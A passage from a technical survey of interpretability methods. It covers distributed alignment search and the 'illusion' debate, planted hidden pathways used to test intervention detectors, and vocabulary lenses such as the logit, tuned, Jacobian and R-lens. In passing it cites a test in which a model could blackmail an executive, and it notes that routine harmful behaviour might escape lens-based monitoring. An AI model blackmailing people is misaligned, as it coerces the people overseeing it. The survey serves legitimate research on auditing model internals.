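| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a component that the rest of the network cannot read, and swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

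Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. An MLP can therefore have such a direction without having learned anything about names. They expect these directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the communicated information as part of its input, so its hidden activations differ between the runs, and patching along some direction in its hidden space will change the output as intended.

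This could also explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact in layers where patching finds little sign of that fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits by changing the hidden activations along a single direction. The effect almost vanished when they removed the null-space part of that direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a pathway the network does not normally use.

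### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as a real part of how networks represent information.

The toy network does have a second description in which v carries the input. Let a be the dot product of h with v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and let b be its dot product with (1, −1, 0)/√2. Then the output is

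2h₂ + h₃ = √2a − √2b + h₃

and on ordinary inputs this is x − x + x. On this description, three directions carry x and two of them cancel. The swap changes a but not b, so they no longer cancel. Nothing in the arithmetic makes one description more correct than the other.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely in real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel. The directions also appear when the MLP weights are random, so they look like a by-product of high dimensionality. This explanation seems better, but it depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units. If we can freely mix their activations, the distinction is much harder to defend.

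Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test would reject the genuine direction, h₃. The output depends only on the component of h along (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, an increase 20% as large as the original.

This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, but a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector would make the result worse, but with rescaling the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. However, the combined direction also passes this rescaled test, because its part outside the null space also points along (0, 2, 1). With only one output, the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test can be more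 informative there.

Their objections to the experiments on facts are stronger than their objections to the experiments on names. For facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each DAS direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. This supports only the trivial hypothesis that the network returns whatever answer the other run gave, and the direction may not work for any other fact. For names, Makelov and colleagues had tested on new names and sentence templates.

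The intervention flips 4.2% of answers in the name task, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference here is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one direction in a component that otherwise contributes almost nothing.

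When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on where the information is stored in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update to a token position must pass through, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

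### Maps that match any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for a rotation, which is a linear map, but the same kind of swap is possible with any invertible map φ in place of the rotation. A nonlinear φ might find variables that a rotation would miss. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task will match any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions:

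- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the activations identify both inputs, so the map φ can be built to select an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

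Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible networks for φ. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with names, for which the proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a nonlinear map, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

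An eight-layer map matched the largest model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once training had finished.

On Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in all three. The linear result alone would normally suggest that the network no longer stores the equality relations in an accessible form in the third layer, but the nonlinear result removes the evidence for that conclusion.

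Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. That map may be an extreme case of overfitting that nobody could learn from limited data and that would fail on new inputs. This limits the theorem's practical importance, but it is a weaker objection to their experiments, which measured accuracy on held-out examples. However, accuracy stayed around 50% for the hypothesis that the network simply copies the first object, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

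Another reply is to allow only linear maps, as Grant and colleagues do. The results with Pythia give this some support, because the accuracy of linear maps broadly followed the model's ability to do the task. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network encodes the variable linearly. The checks developed for probes are also useful, including random labels, untrained networks and comparisons between maps of different complexity, but none of them can establish in advance how complex the map should be.

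### How far interventions move activations

In the toy network, the swap worked only because it created an activation with h₂ = 2, which no input produces. Grant and colleagues show that intervening on activations often moves them outside their natural distribution.

Their simplest proof uses two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. One lies at a distance r to the right of the centre, at (r, 0), and another lies at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

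√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 41% further out than the edge of the disc. They also prove that the only convex shapes that coordinate swaps can never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, some pair of natural activations will produce a point outside it.

They then measured the displacement for three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions. The third method was the version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

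Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They caution that this alone doesn't make any method's conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

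A large displacement may have no effect at all. Setting h₁ to a million in the toy network would create a very unnatural activation and leave the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues describe such cases using the behavioural null space. If ψ is the rest of the network's computation and X is a set of activations, this is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

The behavioural null space of a function ψ contains the displacements that leave ψ's output unchanged. For a single matrix W, it is the ordinary null space, where Wv = 0. Displacements in this space are considered harmless to claims about ψ as a whole, but they could still mislead a researcher studying a layer inside ψ, because they may alter that layer before later computation removes the difference.

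Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher takes the result as evidence of the network's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues give an example in which three units read a four-number activation:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if its units sum to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this difference to each B activation.

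| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the predicted answer, so both would pass a test that checks only the answer. But the first works entirely through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations, while the second uses u₁, which also detects A in ordinary runs.

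A hidden pathway can also have an effect that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a signal from the context. After the first patch, the network answers "A" when this signal is weak but switches to "C" once it exceeds 0.75. Without the patch, the network never answers "C" when the signal is below 1. Tests with a weak signal would therefore miss the change in behaviour.

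### Keeping interventions near natural activations

One remedy is to move the altered activation back to the nearest natural one. In the example above, Grant and colleagues project it onto the line between the two natural A activations. The first patched activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), u₃ falls to zero, and the answer reverts to "B". They take this to confirm that the patch had worked only through the hidden pathway.

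However, the second patched activation projects to the same point, so the answer reverts there too, even though that patch used an ordinary unit. The midpoint between two natural activations isn't necessarily natural itself, and the network doesn't classify this one as A. Projection therefore needs a good description of where natural activations lie. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to learn this for language-model activations.

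Grant and colleagues' own method, the counterfactual latent loss, changes how DAS learns. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target h_CL. They then penalise the distance between the swapped activation ĥ and this target:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times this penalty. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. Larger values would give more weight to staying near the target relative to producing the predicted output.

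A variant of the method applies the penalty only to the coordinates that carry the variables. In a small artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone, without the usual DAS loss, reduced the earth mover's distance in those coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

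Staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence. To distinguish the two, Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the part of an altered activation that lies outside the local natural distribution and adding it to other natural activations. If the outputs change, they treat the divergence as harmful.

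*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses a simpler rule. It flags a patch as pernicious if the patch has a large effect and the patched activation is far from the natural distribution. But any successful patch has a fairly large effect, so among successful patches the rule mostly tests distance from that distribution.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

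Such tests are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to the pretrained language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

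Each planted unit reads the input x̃ of a later MLP along some direction u:

a = ReLU(u · x̃ − b)

The threshold b is set slightly above the highest value of u · x̃ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of those prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that raises u · x̃ above b activates the unit. Some units push the model toward the answer the researcher is trying to produce, and others push in random directions.

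Liu and Chen varied how the pathways affect the rest of the model. The "silent" version adds new units that write directly to the residual stream. The "hijack" version drives one existing neuron, and the "distributed" version drives 64. The "in-range" version drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its range on ordinary prompts, so only the combination is unnatural, just as a height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are each ordinary for an adult but rarely occur together.

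Researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full activation swaps, mean-difference patches and several kinds of distributed alignment search (DAS). They then switched off the planted pathways and reran the interventions to see which ones depended on them. If an intervention had produced the predicted answer but gave a different answer with the pathways off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

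An altered activation's distance from natural activations was a poor sign that an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen measured each altered activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour and from a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest neighbours. On the pronoun task, both measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so successful interventions that used a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. On the agreement task, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62.

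This is probably because a small change can produce the desired answer through a pathway that favours it, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. Nadaf's library uses Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. That measure ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and Grant and colleagues' test ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so both might work well in one setting and mislead in another.

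### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative, hidden-pathway contribution, looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, one layer after another. If LD is the logit difference after the intervention, s is its sign, and m is the median size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts, the score is

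HPC = max(0, s(LD − LD_clamped)) / m

For example, if the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and m is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means that unnatural neuron values contributed as much as the margin of a typical ordinary decision. Displacement in the null space doesn't affect the later neurons, so it scores zero. In a small artificial network, with each detector set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, this test flagged none of these harmless displacements, while the distance measures flagged 93% to 100% of them.

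For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, clamping separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check, because these pathways push individual neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test is designed to detect. In-range pathways are harder to detect, so for these they tried moving each later activation onto a surface fitted to its nearest natural neighbours before clamping. The table gives AUROCs for the pronoun task.

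| Model | Pathway | Distance from fitted surface | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | hijack | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small | in-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | hijack | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | in-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | hijack | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B | in-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hijack | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
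| Qwen2.5-7B | in-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Projection helped in both Pythia models, and it raised Qwen's in-range score on the agreement task from 0.63 to 0.85. But on the pronoun task, no detector worked reliably for in-range pathways in Qwen. Individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, several AUROCs changed by 0.1 or more, and one changed by 0.21.

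### DAS finds the planted pathways

DAS trained on the altered models often used the planted pathways instead of the models' own mechanisms. On the pronoun task, planted pathways other than the in-range kind supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successful interventions. On the agreement task, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

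Liu and Chen also tried "restricted" DAS, which could not use the 32 directions along which the activations vary most, or the direction that DAS had found in the unaltered model. In GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples when one of these three kinds of pathway was present, and every success depended mainly on the pathway.

They then added a penalty for unnatural activations in the later layers, which they tested only on GPT-2. For ordinary DAS on the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes dominated by these pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, successes became rarer, but planted pathways still dominated 92–100% of them. Penalising unnatural behaviour doesn't make a search's remaining successes trustworthy if the search can't reach the genuine direction.

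### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show what the tests can detect, but not how common hidden pathways are in real models. To find out, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. For full swaps, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

Restricted DAS gave a similar result in the Pythia models. When it excluded only the direction with the most variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. Every success scored 1 or below regardless of how many directions were excluded, including all 2,232 successes with the smallest exclusion. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information can extend over many directions, so an intervention can find it outside the most obvious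 ones without using a hidden pathway.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of restricted-DAS successes on the agreement task scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, which pushed neurons that are active on ordinary prompts outside their usual range.

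Liu and Chen call these candidates because there is no planted pathway they could switch off to confirm the explanation. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which would distort the score. Even so, a researcher should be reluctant to use these successes as evidence of how Qwen normally chooses a verb.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token position.

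## Lenses that translate activations into vocabulary words

A lens is a fixed map from an activation to a score for every token in the network's vocabulary. The researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens as a list of words. Probes and activation swaps start from a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a lens can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But someone still has to choose the map, and a map that predicts the network's output well may be performing some of the computation that the network's later layers would do.

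### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream h after an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

This often works because whatever a middle layer adds to the stream is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. *U-Space* (2026) describes the method as approximating all the remaining layers by the identity, as if they changed nothing. The approximation gets worse the more layers it skips. An early layer may store a concept along a direction that the unembedding matrix associates with some other word, or with none. As *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) puts it, the network has not yet rotated these representations into output coordinates.

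*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on an unstated planet, Mars. In layers less than 58% of the way through the network, the logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the upper layers, it showed "Mars" and then "red".

### The tuned lens

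The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by training a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training chooses the matrix A and the offset b so that the result matches the network's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of the common lenses at predicting the next token from any layer, but a poor guide to what the layer contains. On the prompt about Mars, it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but lower on the list, because training had fitted the map to predict the kind of answer that would follow.

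Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's learned matrix A was close to the identity, and removing its bias b eliminated nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. Since b is the same for every input, the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens at those depths hardly depended on the activation.

### Averaging derivatives

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, measures what an activation does to the output instead of what it predicts about the output. Suppose we change the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The final activation at the same or any later position t′ then changes by approximately

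(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final activation changes with one coordinate of the earlier one. Because the network is nonlinear, this matrix varies with the prompt and the position, so the J-lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. It gives one square matrix per layer, which takes the place of all the layers above:

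J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. Pushing an activation along the vector for "spider" makes the network more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at that point or later.

An invented example shows why this differs from training a map to the output. Suppose a coordinate x in a middle layer stores "spider", and out of 100 prompts, x is 1 in the only one about spiders and 0 in the others. The later layers pass x on unchanged as the score for "spider". They also compute a score for "eight", the number of a spider's legs, as 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5). When x is 1, the final scores are therefore 1 for "spider" and 2 for "eight". The table shows how three maps would read x = 1.

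| Map | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the final scores, 100 prompts | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative in the spider prompt only | 1 | 4 |
| Derivative averaged over 100 prompts | 1 | 0.04 |

The regression reproduces the final scores, so it puts "eight" first even though the middle layer has not computed it. The derivative in the spider prompt has the same fault, because the ReLU is on there and responds strongly to x. The ReLU is off in the other 99 prompts, so averaging the derivatives over all 100 nearly removes "eight" and leaves "spider". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, argues more generally that a tiny increase in a concept on an arbitrary prompt is too small to trigger the further computation the concept normally would, so the derivative mostly picks up the concept itself.

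This advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use to motivate a related method, states that for a Gaussian variable x with mean μ and covariance Σ,

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is an average derivative, and the right side is the linear regression slope. If activations were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, the two methods would give the same map. They differ in the example because "spider" is usually absent and occasionally strong, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

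Averaging also determines which concepts the lens can detect. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens favours directions whose influence grows through the layers, persists across positions and stays consistent between contexts. Tests on open models supported this. A concept that the network uses only briefly, or in a different way each time, would presumably tend to cancel out in the average.

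Including later positions also matters. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it needs to name a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in quantitative tests, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later positions.

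### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the network uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the two words. The amounts of each vector in the activation are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for the two vectors not being at right angles. The edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

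where σ swaps the two numbers in c. If an activation contains 3 units of the "Soccer" vector and 0.5 of the "Rugby" vector, the edit subtracts 2.5 units of the first and adds 2.5 of the second. Everything outside the plane of those two vectors stays the same.

Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the model's activations at every position, it answered "Rugby". The same procedure worked across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, with replacement words that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

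A swap can succeed even if the lens has missed some of what the network represents about the concept. To find out how much the lens had missed, Gurnee and colleagues first defined the part of an activation that it can read. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. They therefore allowed only combinations of a few lens vectors, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. J-space is their name for the set of activations that these combinations can produce.

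They then built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the best combination of 16 lens vectors and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

| Swapped | Median share of the concept vector's variance | Replacement reached the top five answers |
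|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The small effect of the remainder could have been indirect, with later layers detecting the concept and writing it back into the J-space. To check, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the relevant lens coordinates at every position and layer to their values in the unmodified run, and the effect disappeared.

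The three swaps had been rescaled to the same size. The J-space part accounts for 6–7% of the variance and is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so it had to be enlarged nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part has more influence for its size, and would overstate the J-space part's contribution in an ordinary run. It is also somewhat circular, because lens vectors are defined as directions that make the network output particular words, and one would expect them to change which word it outputs.

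### Unspoken steps

A better test is to swap a word that isn't itself the answer and see whether the answer changes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and replacements chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" vector already contains some of "8" and the swap simply replaces one answer with another, because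 in that case both swaps should work at the same depth.

As before, the researchers built probes without using the lens, this time for the intermediate concepts in 90 such questions, and split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping lens vectors (60%), although that part accounted for only 10–15% of the probes' variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the J-space coordinates were clamped. This is stronger evidence than the sports experiment because the swapped word never appears in the model's output.

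The lens can also show the order of steps in a computation. When Opus 4.5 evaluated "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the readout in that order at successively deeper layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the lens showed "fight" as the planned final word. Swapping the planned word to "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme.

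Other swaps tested whether the model uses the same lens vector to answer different kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens, particularly with numbers.

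### Present in the lens but not used

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks.

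They also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification was almost unaffected. Removing the vectors hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

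This limits what one can infer from an empty readout. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space serves reasoning in which a result has to be available to many later computations, and that routine processing goes on elsewhere. They liken this to the global workspace, a theory of which information in the human brain is available for report and deliberate reasoning. The review doesn't judge that analogy but accepts that the lens gives access to something like a working memory. Whether or not the analogy holds, a harmful behaviour that had become routine might never appear in the lens. The J-space explains at most 10% of the variance in whole activations beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the rest may be involved in the processing that the removal experiment left intact, so it could still matter to behaviour.

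### From a list of words to a claim

The lens can only represent concepts that have their own token. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "black", the first part of "blackmail". For a question whose unstated step was photosynthesis, it showed "phot". A reader who knows the context can guess the full word, but the interpretation then depends partly on that guess.

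Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages and looked for the direction that best distinguished them from the activations for other words. This lens could read "blackmail" as a single word. Swapping its "Tchaikovsky" vector for its "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do this. But the template lens is close to a regression, and it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

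Words at the top of the list can also be misleading. After a model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read 80-word lists from a single category, nearly all the category's words appeared in the readout by the time it had read the first few items, including words it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category through a cluster of related words, so "whale" in the readout is weak evidence that it is representing whales in particular.

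The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a fact about spiders or three unconnected topics. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or concepts that people fail to recognise. The words that appear also depend on the question the model is asked and on its training after the initial phase of text prediction. Barez and colleagues put the most informative layers of Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of its depth. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly show the next token.

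### Replications

The reviewer reports mixed results from replicating the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests with other languages and with misspelled words succeeded. Swaps had only a weak effect on which item the model named, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer suggests that experimental mistakes or the model's lower ability may be the cause.

The replication of the two-step questions matters most for the claim about reasoning, but it was inconclusive. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. The model may not have worked in two steps. For "the capital of the country that makes champagne", it could combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capital cities and arrive at "Paris" without first identifying the country as France. The timing of the swaps is evidence against this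 explanation in Claude. The reviewer thinks the questions were too easy to rule it out in Qwen.

The reviewer's team also found something unexpected in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise the puns. The result is preliminary. A model without such tokens might represent the same thing, but the lens would have no single token to show for it.

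The reviewer accepts the paper's main claims and recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses during an investigation. He expects it to miss concepts and to produce many false positives, so a striking word in its output needs further testing.

A separate attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's next token better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting the J-lens on more text didn't change this. That result alone is not very damaging, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places further on, where its design should have helped. Neither test measured how well the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate steps, and the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million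 parameters. Still, the failure is a good reason to check a J-lens on each new model before relying on it.

### Better readouts from early layers

The noise in early layers may arise because those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because the J-lens fails to read what is there. Blank and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Software computes a Jacobian by working backwards from the output one layer at a time, and errors can build up along the way.

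The R-lens changes how this backward calculation treats the network's nonlinear parts, but doesn't change the network's computation. It holds the divisor in each normalisation step constant and treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. Where an MLP multiplies two signals together, the R-lens divides the credit equally between them instead of counting it twice. Otherwise, the procedure is the same as for the J-lens.

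The R-lens showed some concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens did. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it in layer 14. At "Jordan" in a question about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared in layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. Other concepts appeared only in the R-lens. At "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked "Italy" below 1,000th.

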